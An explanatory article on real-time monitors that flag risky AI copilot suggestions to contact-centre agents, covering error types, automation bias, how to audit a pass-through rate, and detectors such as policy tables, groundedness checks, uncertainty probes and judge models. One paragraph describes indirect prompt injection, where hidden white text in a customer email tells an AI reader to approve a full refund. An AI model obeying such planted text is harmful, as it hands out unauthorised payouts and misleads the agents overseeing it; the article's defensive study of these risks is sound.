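# Real-time monitors that flag risky AI suggestions to customer service agents

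## What the monitor watches during a customer conversation

Many contact centres now give their customer service agents (the people who talk to customers) a copilot, an AI system that follows the call or chat and suggests what to say or do next. A real-time monitor is a second piece of software that scores each suggestion for risk as it appears. When the score is high enough, the agent sees a flag, a warning meant to make them check the suggestion before acting on it. The copilot will sometimes be wrong, and an agent with a customer waiting has limited attention. The monitor is meant to direct that attention to the suggestions that most need it.

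Suppose a retailer cuts its refund limit from 60 days after purchase to 30 on Monday, but nobody updates the knowledge base, the collection of articles from which the copilot draws its answers, until Friday. On Wednesday a customer asks for a refund on something she bought 45 days ago. The copilot retrieves the old article and suggests telling her that she qualifies, although she doesn't under the new limit. If the agent relays the suggestion, the company has to either pay a refund that its policy rules out or withdraw a promise. *Agent Assist Safety* (Carter, 2026), an article in the trade publication CX Today, describes this kind of delay as a routine way for copilots to drift off policy, but gives no figures for how often it happens.

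### From the customer's question to the agent's choice

Most vendors' copilots follow a similar sequence. If the conversation is a phone call rather than a chat, software first turns the speech into text. Cisco documents this flow for its Webex Contact Center, where suggestions appear when the agent clicks a button or automatically as the conversation develops.

The copilot then has to work out what the customer wants to know and when to look for an answer. In Google Cloud's *Proactive generative knowledge assist*, each customer message starts a new search by default, but an administrator can choose a different trigger, such as the end of an utterance. *Beyond RAG* (Agrawal, Gummuluri and Spera, 2024) describes a copilot called Minerva CQ that uses a rolling window of five conversational turns, because checking every turn for a question took too much computing. Agents using an earlier version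 typed their own searches, often bare keywords that returned poor material, so the copilot now proposes well-formed questions. *Redefining CX with Agentic AI* (Agrawal, De Maria and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, gives the example of a customer who wants "a travel plan". The copilot turns this into a question the knowledge base can answer, asking which travel offers are available.

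The next step is retrieval, which draws on both general material, such as the refund policy, and details about the customer, such as the date of her purchase. The copilot that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built at Airbnb (*Agent-in-the-Loop*, 2025) searches customer guides, internal policies, workflows and past cases, along with changing facts such as the status of a reservation. Minerva CQ looks up the caller's record at the start of a call and picks names, email addresses and account numbers out of the transcript as the customer mentions them.

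A language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For common questions, some copilots use a stored answer instead, which is faster. Stored answers go out of date just as policy articles do, so Agrawal and colleagues remove outdated entries as part of maintaining their system. The whole sequence usually takes a few seconds.

The agent may see a sentence to send or an action to approve. When a bank customer disputes a charge, IBM's product pulls up the recent transactions, pre-fills the dispute form and recommends steps for the agent to confirm. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes a product from Amazon's cloud division that can retrieve an order history, calculate a refund and start the return. With a copilot like that, the mistake about the 60-day limit would show the agent a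 wrong sentence and could also start a return.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba with 5,940 agents, about half of whom received a copilot that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Only the agent could see these suggestions, and could send one with a single click, copy and edit it first, or ignore it. When agents used a suggestion, they mostly sent it unchanged. On an average working day, an agent with the copilot sent an unchanged suggestion in about 22% of chats and an edited one in about 7%. These agents all had less than a year in the job, and the suggestions covered only the opening stage of a chat, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere. The agents were also handling between two and three chats at once on average, which leaves little time to look up a policy.

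### Where the monitor sits

The monitor runs after a suggestion appears and before the agent decides what to do with it. It receives the suggestion, along with the transcript, retrieved articles and customer record behind it. Ideally it also receives information the copilot lacked, such as a log of recent policy changes. If the monitor's score exceeds a threshold, the agent sees the suggestion with a flag and can still send, edit or ignore it. Otherwise, the agent sees the suggestion as usual. In the refund call, a useful flag would point to Monday's change.

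A monitor leaves the decision with the agent, unlike some similar systems. AWS's guardrails for answer recommendations filter out inappropriate responses, redact personal data and limit fabricated content. They change what the agent receives but do not prompt the agent to question it. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is technically very similar to a monitor, which the company T-Tech runs in live customer support. A second model, called a critic, scores each consequential action that the copilot proposes, such as sending a message or closing a chat. The score determines whether the software acts on its own or hands control to a person, so a low score produces a handover rather than a warning about a particular suggestion.

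People can also do the monitor's job. *Introducing Caddy* describes a UK government copilot for customer service advisers in which an experienced supervisor reviews every answer before the adviser sees it. Each review takes some of the supervisor's time.

The monitor superficially resembles three better-known tools. One is the compliance prompt, which checks the agent's own conduct rather than the copilot's output. It might remind an agent to verify the caller's identity, for example. The software company CallMiner sells real-time alerts that, according to destinationCRM's *CallMiner Adds AI to Real-Time Agent Performance and Customer Experience*, reinforce required processes while the agent is talking. When the wrong refund answer appears on the screen, the agent has not yet done anything that a compliance prompt could catch.

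Other tools watch autonomous bots. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes one that follows a customer's conversation with a bot and escalates the conversation to a human supervisor for review. The bot talks to the customer directly, so no agent can question a suggestion before the customer sees it.

Quality review happens later. Borovkov and colleagues report that trained evaluators at T-Tech scored 400 randomly chosen chats a day from each slice of traffic on a scale from 0 to 100, deducting points for faults such as misinformation or a missed identity check. These reviewers could find the mistaken refund promise if the chat was in their sample, but only after the customer had heard it.

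### The kinds of wrong suggestion

A suggestion is wrong if following it would mislead the customer, break policy or cause a wrong action. Agents' rejections are a poor guide to which suggestions are wrong. Borovkov and colleagues collected 9,370 suggestions that agents rejected over four days, sorted them into seven groups, had annotators read 100 from each group and scaled up the results. They estimate that model errors caused 43.2% of the rejections. Another 37.2% were of acceptable suggestions, which agents rejected because they wanted softer wording, made an optional extra check or took another permitted route. Limits of the environment, such as images that the model could not read, explained 6.9%, and the rest were a mixture. The sample also omits wrong suggestions that agents accepted, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

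The best-known kind of wrong suggestion is a claim that no source supports. Google Cloud's documentation contains a mild example. A customer asks when a refund will arrive, and the sample answer promises it 7 days after the return is processed, minus shipping and service fees. The source snippet beside the answer allows up to 7 additional business days for the processing itself once the package reaches the seller, and it doesn't mention fees. The full article may cover both points, but an agent could not tell from the snippet.

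The refund after 45 days is a different problem, because the copilot's suggestion matches its source but the source is out of date. A groundedness check, which tests whether the supplied sources support the claims in a suggestion, would pass it because the article gives 60 days. To catch this error, the monitor needs information about Monday's change from somewhere other than the article.

A suggestion can also state a true fact about the wrong customer or order. For example, a customer with two open orders asks when the second will arrive, and the copilot gives the delivery date of the first. One plausible cause of such mix-ups is faulty handling of the conversation's context. An internal analysis at T-Tech attributed up to roughly 26% of rejections to the way the software assembled and trimmed the copilot's input, which sometimes lost crucial messages. That figure covers all the resulting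 errors and does not separate out facts from the wrong customer or order.

A suggestion can break company policy even when its facts are right. The copilot might correctly identify a late fee and suggest that the agent waive it, when only a manager may do so. Carter points out that companies often keep such limits in PDFs and training slides, where the software cannot enforce them.

The copilot may propose the wrong action, such as a cancellation when a customer asks to exchange a pair of shoes. At T-Tech, one frequent error was proposing to close a conversation before the necessary steps were complete. Errors like these can be hard to see in system logs because the software may record a success whenever a command runs, even if it was the wrong one.

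Omissions are hard for a monitor to detect. Suppose a copilot drafts a friendly summary of an instalment plan but leaves out a statement about interest that the agent must give. Every sentence in the draft may be true, so a monitor that only checks each claim will miss the omission. To catch it, the monitor has to identify which statement is required. Carter raises the related case of a copilot that softens a mandatory disclosure while paraphrasing it.

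Finally, a customer can plant an instruction in an email to the contact centre. A line in the email, perhaps hidden as white text on a white background, might tell any AI system that reads it to treat the account as approved for a full refund. The copilot reads the email as part of the case and suggests the refund. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and Carter cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that technical fixes will not fully eliminate it. A monitor built on a language model is also vulnerable if it reads the same email.

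These kinds overlap in practice. Their consequences range from an awkward greeting to money sent to the wrong account, which is one reason a single threshold may not suit them all.

### Two expectations about flags

The case for a monitor rests largely on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other available information. In the refund call, an agent shows this bias if Monday's policy notice is in their inbox and they relay the 60-day answer without opening it. Carter argues that handling-time targets push agents to do this, and that they soon stop questioning each recommendation. This is plausible, but Carter is a trade journalist and provides no measurements of the problem.

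The argument against these monitors rests on alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts because they are numerous, repetitive or often false. An agent could already have seen thirty flags this shift, nearly all of them on correct suggestions. The flag on the refund looks the same as the others, so with a customer on the line, the agent may ignore it.

Optimists think agents follow wrong suggestions mainly because they don't know when to check them, and that a flag can show them when. Pessimists expect the monitor to raise so many unhelpful flags that agents learn to click past them, including the few that matter. We can compare these views using the pass-through rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that agents follow or relay to customers. If the optimists are right, flags should lower this rate and keep it down after the novelty wears off. To make the comparison, we first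 need to know how many wrong suggestions agents already catch without flags.

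## How often agents catch wrong suggestions without a flag

The best field evidence comes from the Alibaba experiment, because its chat logs record what agents did with the copilot's suggestions. But Alibaba ran the experiment to test whether the copilot improved service, so the researchers had to infer which suggestions were wrong.

### What the copilot changed at Alibaba

For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave the copilot to 2,895 randomly chosen agents, while another 3,045 worked without it. Together they handled about 2.56 million chats about problems after a purchase, such as refunds, exchanges and shipping fees.

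Ni and colleagues found that access to the copilot made agents slightly faster. The time needed to identify the customer's issue fell by 8.2% (about 3 seconds), and whole chats became 1.1% shorter (about 6 seconds). Average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within three days, roughly 38%, didn't change. These averages include many agents who rarely used the copilot. For an agent who went from never using it to using it in every chat, the estimated effects are about four times as large, but the share of repeat contacts still doesn't change.

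Repeat contacts are a poor way to detect errors, so they don't establish that wrong suggestions did little harm. A customer who gets a refund the policy rules out has no reason to complain, and one who hears the wrong delivery date may not discover the error within three days.

The effect of access also varied widely between agents. Ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents rated lowest before the experiment, but fell by 0.28 points among the highest-rated fifth, whose repeat contacts also rose slightly. Ni and colleagues think the copilot disrupted the routines of the best agents, who spent longer away in other chats when they used it. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean, because agents with unusually bad ratings one month tend to get better ones the next, with or without a copilot. The published model doesn't appear to correct for this with a separate time trend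 for each fifth.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is an earlier field study of technical support for businesses. According to Ni and colleagues, it found that a GPT-based copilot increased the number of issues resolved per hour, most of all for less skilled and less experienced agents, and left average service quality unchanged. This is good evidence that copilots can make agents more productive, but the number of resolved issues doesn't show how many wrong suggestions agents failed to catch.

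### Suggestions that didn't match the recorded issue

Alibaba's agents must record an issue category, such as refund or repair, when a chat ends. Ni and colleagues used keywords to infer the category of the copilot's suggestion, then checked whether it matched the one the agent recorded. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the agent sent it, with or without edits.

| Agents, by earlier customer ratings | Adopted when the category matched | Adopted when it did not | Average decision time |
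|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% | 7.7 seconds |
| Second fifth | 26.7% | 22.6% | 7.4 seconds |
| Middle fifth | 23.1% | 19.7% | 6.1 seconds |
| Fourth fifth | 19.1% | 16.0% | 6.3 seconds |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% | 6.4 seconds |

The best agents seem better at stopping errors mostly because they use the copilot less. If every mismatch were an error, the third column would be close to a pass-through rate, and these agents would seem more than twice as good at stopping errors as the worst. But they also did not use about 80% of the suggestions that matched. An agent who ignores every suggestion has a pass-through rate of zero without detecting any errors.

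The gap between the columns is a better guide to whether agents can tell good suggestions from bad ones. It is 3.4 percentage points for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and 4.2 for the highest-rated fifth. Ni and colleagues conclude that the data do not show top agents to be better at spotting errors. That seems right, although the proportions leave some doubt, because a mismatch reduced adoption by about 20% among the top agents and by only 8% among the bottom ones.

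A mismatch is only a rough proxy for an error, partly because the agent records the final category. If the copilot mistakes an exchange for a refund and the agent accepts this and records a refund, the suggestion counts as a match. Errors that fully mislead agents can therefore go uncounted.

But many mismatches are harmless. About 24% of the suggestions were generic, such as "How may I help you?", and the researchers counted these as mismatches unless the customer was making contact for the first time. They also counted the 7% that contained none of the keywords. The categories are also very broad. Around 77% of the chats concerned refunds, so a suggestion with the wrong refund limit would usually match. The 60-day answer from the refund call would count as a match.

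The small gap is therefore consistent with two explanations. Agents may barely check suggestions before sending them, or they may catch most of the real errors, but the mismatched group contains so few of these that the effect is barely visible.

The decision times slightly support the first explanation. Six to eight seconds is enough to read a sentence or two and glance at the order, but probably not to look up a policy. The top agents decided faster than the bottom fifth, but the difference nearly vanished once the researchers adjusted for the day and other conditions, so it isn't evidence that the top agents took less care.

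### Experiments where researchers know the right answer

Experiments avoid the proxy problem because the researchers know which suggestions are wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI advice (about 7%), experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. The pass-through rate would be higher, because the 560 include cases where the advice was correct.

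*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Members of the public switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9%.

In both experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A copilot's suggestion often arrives before the agent has worked out what to say, so the agent has no answer of their own to compare it with. I expect agents to miss more errors than the participants did.

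Reviewers can catch many errors when they know the case and have time. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, around forty times as long as Alibaba's agents took to handle a suggestion.

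Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their real work. This is mildly encouraging, because agents know their work too. But the survey attributes the crowd workers' bias to trying to finish as many tasks as possible, and an agent with a handling-time target has some of the same motive.

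Studies that record only final decisions don't show whether people doubted or checked the AI's answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on AI systems that give information on an organisation's behalf or in similar settings. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism.

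In the refund call, an agent might think that 60 days sounds too long and search the knowledge base, which still contains the old article. The search confirms the wrong answer, and the agent relays it. A study that recorded only the final message couldn't distinguish this agent from one who never checked. The agent who searched needs better information, which a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not supply.

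### Why agents may not check

Checking a suggestion usually takes more effort than accepting it. At Alibaba an agent can send a suggestion with one click, while looking up a policy means turning away from the conversation. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested the effect of effort by asking people to review tables that an AI had annotated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experiment had 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer errors when a correction required extra work.

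The evidence is mixed on whether time targets and concurrent chats make this worse, though we would expect them to. Alibaba surveyed 834 agents five months after its experiment, and 66.9% said they tended to follow the copilot during busy periods, against 8.8% when the workload was light. In the logs, however, Ni and colleagues found that each additional concurrent chat lowered the chance of an agent using a suggestion by about 0.6 percentage points. Perhaps very busy agents stop looking at the suggestion box. Neither result shows whether agents checked the suggestions they used. Among the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of wrong switches stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger.

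Wrong suggestions also tend to read as well as correct ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people can mistake a language model's fluent, confident wording for reliability. A copilot working from the outdated article may give the 60-day limit with no sign of doubt, while a colleague who half-remembers the refund limit will often sound unsure.

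Finally, agents may never learn that they relayed an error. If the company withdraws the refund promise a week later, the customer may well reach a different agent. The share of chats in which Alibaba's agents sent a suggestion unchanged rose steadily over the four weeks, while the share with edits stayed roughly flat. This could mean that agents were learning when the copilot was useful or becoming complacent. Without feedback on errors, it's hard for the agents or their managers to know which. Even seeing a few errors doesn't necessarily change people's habits. In *Bias in the Loop*, the accuracy of the first three tables had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven.

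### Agents also ignore good suggestions

Many agents already make little use of copilots, so these obstacles don't necessarily mean that agents should trust them less. About 18% of the Alibaba agents with access never used the copilot, and agents overall didn't use 77% of the suggestions that matched the recorded issue. Some of them will have typed an equally good answer themselves, so not all of those suggestions were wasted. Borovkov and colleagues estimated that over a third of the suggestions that agents rejected at T-Tech were acceptable.

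Healthcare has a similar pattern. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. Weak drafts may partly explain the low use, as *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all drafts. Drafts also take time to read. In a primary care study of 10,679 replies, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, reading times were longer when drafts were available, and the time spent replying did not change.

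Agents can lose accuracy by ignoring good suggestions. Nava developed a chatbot for caseworkers who help people claim public benefits, and describes a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers and a 14-week live pilot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. Yet use tended to decline during the pilot.

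More suspicion therefore also leads to more wrongful rejections, meaning refusals of correct suggestions. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The sceptics in *Bias in the Loop* corrected more errors but also changed more annotations that were already right. They were still more accurate overall in that task.

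Whether more vigilance helps in a contact centre depends heavily on the base rate, the share of suggestions that are wrong. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and agents relay 40% of those and reject 10% of the correct ones. Then 20 errors reach customers and 95 good suggestions go unused. If a campaign for more vigilance halves the pass-through rate but doubles wrongful rejections, it stops 10 errors and loses another 95 good suggestions. That is worthwhile if the errors are payments to the wrong account, but not if they are awkward greetings. Agents can sometimes avoid this trade-off. The cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* followed wrong advice less often than the public but were no more reluctant to follow correct advice.

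### Estimating the pass-through rate

A contact centre can use logs and an audit to measure how often its own agents catch wrong suggestions without a flag. The logs need to record each suggestion, the sources behind it, whether the agent sent it unchanged, edited it or ignored it, and what the agent finally said or did.

Auditors then take a random sample from each of these three groups. They judge each suggestion against the policy in force at the time, without first seeing what the agent did with it, so that the agent's choice doesn't sway them. For each wrong suggestion, they read the rest of the conversation to see whether the error reached the customer. The agent may have fixed the mistake while editing the suggestion, or ignored the suggestion and typed the same wrong answer.

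Here is an invented example for a month with 100,000 suggestions, where the auditors read 500 from each group.

| What the agent did | Suggestions in the month | Wrong, out of 500 | Error reached the customer, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent it unchanged | 20,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Edited it first | 5,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Ignored it | 75,000 | 40 | 5 |

The groups differ in size, so the auditors have to scale up each group's count before adding them. Each audited suggestion represents 40 suggestions in the unchanged group, 10 in the edited group and 150 in the ignored group. This gives 800 + 500 + 6,000 = 7,300 wrong suggestions, a base rate of 7.3%. Of these, 800 + 200 + 750 = 1,750 reached customers. The estimated pass-through rate is 1,750 / 7,300, or about 24%. If the auditors had assumed that ignored suggestions did no harm, they would have estimated 14%.

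The estimate is uncertain because the figure of 750 errors in the ignored group is extrapolated from only five errors in a sample of 500. The true number could plausibly be between about 240 and 1,740, and that range alone puts the pass-through rate between 17% and 38%. The auditors should therefore read more of the ignored suggestions, even though most will contain no errors.

When wrong suggestions are rare, auditors have to review many suggestions to estimate the pass-through rate precisely. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, a simple random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 wrong ones, and an estimated pass-through rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Auditors can find more errors for the same effort by oversampling risky suggestions, such as those that cite a recently changed policy, and giving them less weight in the final calculation.

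Some agents would have made the same mistake without the copilot. An agent who missed Monday's notice, for example, might have promised the refund from memory. The pass-through rate includes these cases, so it overstates the harm the copilot causes, although a flag could still prevent these mistakes. The company would need a comparison group working without the copilot, as Alibaba had, to estimate how many mistakes the copilot causes.

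The same audit can estimate wrongful rejections if the auditors check whether agents who ignored a correct suggestion gave an equally good answer. It is best to do all this before switching on any flags, because flags will change what agents accept. The company can then reuse the audited suggestions to test whether a monitor gives the wrong ones higher scores.

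## Scoring each suggestion before the agent acts on it

A monitor needs several checks and a way to combine their results, because no single check catches every kind of wrong suggestion. An outdated refund limit, a delivery date for the wrong order and a missing statement about interest, for example, have little in common. The errors that the checks can find depend on the information they receive.

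### What the monitor reads

The monitor receives the suggestion, the transcript, the retrieved articles and the customer record. It helps to separate any proposed action from the wording for the customer and to include the dates when each article applies.

The last input is a set of policy tables, which hold the company's current rules in a form software can look up. One row might set the refund limit at 30 days, effective Monday, and another might restrict late-fee waivers to managers. Many companies would have to build these tables, and a table goes out of date if nobody maintains it. It is probably safest for the person who approves a policy change to enter it in the table at the same time. The monitor then has Monday's change on Monday, even if the knowledge base isn't updated until Friday.

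### Fixed rules for amounts, dates and eligibility

In the refund call, a fixed rule compares the 45 days since the purchase with the 30-day limit in the policy table and determines within milliseconds that the customer doesn't qualify. Similar rules can check that an order belongs to the caller, that a discount is within the agent's authority, or that a summary of an instalment plan includes the required statement about interest.

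In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested rules of this kind on LLM agents, which are AI programs that complete tasks with software tools. One rule recalculated the program's stated total from the data it had received, and another checked that it had taken every required step. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs. A statistical monitor that looked for unusual behaviour caught 54% of the failures and wrongly flagged 17% of the correct runs.

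Dubey wrote the rules after inspecting failures in those same runs, so a second test on 120 later runs is fairer. The unchanged rules caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 correct runs. That is impressive, although with only 64 correct runs, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 5%. The tasks also had clear totals and required steps, which many customer questions lack.

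Rules miss anything nobody thought to write a rule for. They can also fail on ordinary language, for example if the copilot writes "a couple of months" instead of "60 days". They raise false alarms when the customer record is missing a legitimate exception, such as a manager's promise to extend the refund period.

### Checking each claim against the sources

A groundedness check splits the suggestion into claims and compares each one with the retrieved passages, the transcript and the customer record. For example, "You'll get a full refund within 7 days" contains at least three claims: that the customer will get a refund, that it will be for the full amount, and that it will arrive within a week. One unsupported claim is enough to make the suggestion risky, so it usually takes the score of its least-supported claim.

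*FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models verify claims about contact-centre conversations. The researchers work at Cresta, which makes AI software for contact centres. A typical claim was that a customer chose an insurance plan because it covered a specific dentist. The instructions told the models to verify the plain facts first (there is a plan, and it covers dentists), then the interpretations, then the link between them. The last step matters because a customer can choose a plan and mention a dentist without choosing the plan for that reason.

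People also found it hard to judge the claims consistently. Without guidelines, two annotators reached an agreement score of only 0.28, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Guidelines raised the score to 0.58. It reached 0.82 after the annotators discussed their disagreements and the researchers removed claims that people could reasonably judge either way.

The final test set had 410 claims, 65 of them unsupported. Shin and colleagues tried 17 models with four sets of instructions, and the best combination had an F1 score of 0.86, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. If the two were equal, the model would find about 56 of the 65 unsupported claims and wrongly flag about nine supported ones. Small, fast models did much worse. GPT-4.1-nano scored between 0.29 and 0.50, and asking it to reason before answering lowered its score.

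These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the conversations were synthetic and the test set left out the ambiguous claims, so the same models would probably do worse on live calls. The claims also described what customers said and why, while many suggestions are about company policy.

Specialised detectors are faster. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compares several on RAGTruth, a public dataset of AI answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The paper's own method gives the sources, question and finished answer to a separate language model, which processes them without generating any text. A simple classifier uses that model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the answer contains something unsupported. The method needs only the finished text, so it also works when the copilot runs on another company's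 closed model.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen unsupported answer higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that marks unsupported passages | 0.864 | 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe, smallest reading model | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe, largest reading model | 0.894 | 198 ms |
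| Classifier and largest probe, averaged | 0.924 | at least 198 ms |
| MiniCheck, an older claim verifier | 0.663 | 131 ms on an older chip |
| Smallest reading model, asked for a verdict | 0.661 | 41 ms on another machine |

The last row used a single untuned prompt, so another prompt might do better. But the result fits those for small models in *FECT*.

A contact centre should expect an AUROC below 0.924. About 35% of the RAGTruth test answers contained something unsupported, which is far more than most copilots should produce. On answers from the two models that made such errors about 10% of the time, the combined detector's AUROC was about 0.86 to 0.87, and its F1 at the default threshold fell from 0.82 to between 0.56 and 0.58. The training data also contained no dialogue. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied the probes alone to a separate set of dialogues, AUROC was between 0.68 and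 0.80.

Groundedness checks can also flag correct suggestions. For example, a check might flag advice to unplug a router for ten seconds because no retrieved article mentions it. *HalluDetect* (2025), which describes a detector for legal chatbots, reports this problem with answers that draw on general knowledge. Its remedies are to retrieve twice as many documents and to filter out trivial errors with a severity score.

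A groundedness check also misses omissions, and it can pass a true fact about the wrong order if both orders are in the customer record.

### Measuring the copilot's uncertainty

Some checks estimate how uncertain the copilot's model was about its answer. The simplest is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If six of ten answers give a refund limit of 60 days and four give 30, the suggestion deserves more suspicion than if all ten agree.

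Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. Software groups the answers by meaning, so "60 days" and "sixty days" count as the same, and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten matching answers score 0, and a six-to-four split scores about 0.67.

Measuring semantic entropy takes too long for most live conversations because it requires generating several complete answers and comparing their meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that ten answers can require 45 comparisons. Its own version reaches the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average, but still needs several. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the extra answers by estimating the entropy from the model's internal state as it writes a single answer.

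Later probes predict errors directly. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine details, it caught about 70% of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues don't consider this reliable enough for production.

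Their probes also target false statements about the world and were not trained to find contradictions of a supplied document. An agent more often needs to know whether a suggestion matches the policy or order in front of them.

Two other papers examine the timing of such checks. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the first word or word fragment of an unsupported passage is much easier to detect than the rest. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats detection as a trade-off between reacting quickly and avoiding false alarms. Copilot suggestions are usually only a few sentences long, so waiting for the full text adds little delay, and checking the text as it is generated is less useful than it would be for a long report.

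Internal signals may be more useful for proposed actions. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) looks for disorder in a model's attention, which weighs different parts of its input. On a small Llama model, this caught 98.2% of faulty software commands, such as those with invented parameters. The researchers deliberately prioritised catching faults over avoiding false alarms, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the check would interrupt an agent.

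All these methods work poorly when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four kinds of detector on errors that a model repeated in every sample, and all four did badly. Larger models made such errors at least as often as smaller ones. In the refund call, the copilot uses the same outdated article for every sample, so it may well answer 60 days every time, which would make the semantic entropy zero.

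### Asking a second model to judge

The monitor can also send the suggestion and its context to a second language model, which judges whether following the suggestion would mislead the customer or break policy. This model can detect problems that are hard to write as rules, such as a softened disclosure or a cancellation offered to someone who wanted an exchange. The check needs at least one extra model call, which typically takes half a second to several seconds.

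An early retail study, *RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System* (Veturi, Vaichal and colleagues, 2024), compared two copilots at The Home Depot on 1,000 real chats. After each chat, ChatGPT-3.5 labelled the copilot's suggestion correct, incorrect or unsure, given the customer's question and the human agent's actual reply. Both ChatGPT-3.5 and human annotators found fewer hallucinations from the newer copilot, with reported reductions of 4.8% and 27.5% respectively, though the two figures may not use the same scale. A live monitor couldn't use this method because it has to score the suggestion before the agent replies.

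*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues at the bank NatWest, 2026) describes a chatbot that questions customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and routes their cases. Its guardrails identified hallucinated replies with over 95% accuracy, and hate speech and planted instructions with over 98%. These results are encouraging, but they come from prepared examples of good and bad replies. Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether a monitor catches errors in live use, because if 5% of suggestions are wrong, a monitor that never flags anything is also 95% accurate.

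Atreya and colleagues also compared an automated judge with human experts. Their ratings matched in 79% to 92% of cases on factual accuracy, compliance and similar criteria, but in only about 60% on empathy and customer frustration. For yes-or-no ratings, 60% may be little better than chance. A contact centre should therefore be wary of using an automated judge to flag a suggestion's tone.

Companies also need to test how well a judge works on their own material. Dubey first assumed that a judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of correct runs. When he measured one, it caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. It found all 21 cases in which the program had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the program had received corrupted data.

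Training on local examples may help. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes how people reviewed every reply that a judge model called a hallucination. The false alarms then became training examples of difficult but correct replies. However, other language models checked the replies that the judge passed, so an error that all the models missed could enter the training data as a correct reply.

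### Shared blind spots

The refund suggestion can pass most of these checks. It passes the groundedness check because the old article supports it, and a judge that reads the same article has no basis for flagging it. Repeated samples may well agree too. The policy table catches the error because it contains information the copilot never received.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, show how strongly an outdated source can mislead a model. They collected 317 cases in which official information on medicine, law, software or platform policy had changed. When they gave the models an outdated document, a Llama model changed 30% of its previously correct answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model changed 37%. When they also told the models to follow the document, these rates rose to 66% and 75%. A judge told to trust the retrieved passages faces much the same risk.

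Ahmed and colleagues also found that adding dates helped only modestly, but stating when the old information stopped applying made the larger models switch to the right answer almost every time. So if the monitor passes the old article to a judge, it should include a note that the 60-day limit ended on Sunday, which is much more useful than the date of the last edit.

Age alone is also a poor sign of error, because many old policies still apply. *Chronofy* (2026) scored answers to 897 news questions by the age of their sources and got an AUROC of 0.479, no better than guessing. The score flagged about a quarter of the answers that were confidently wrong, but it would raise too many false alarms to use alone.

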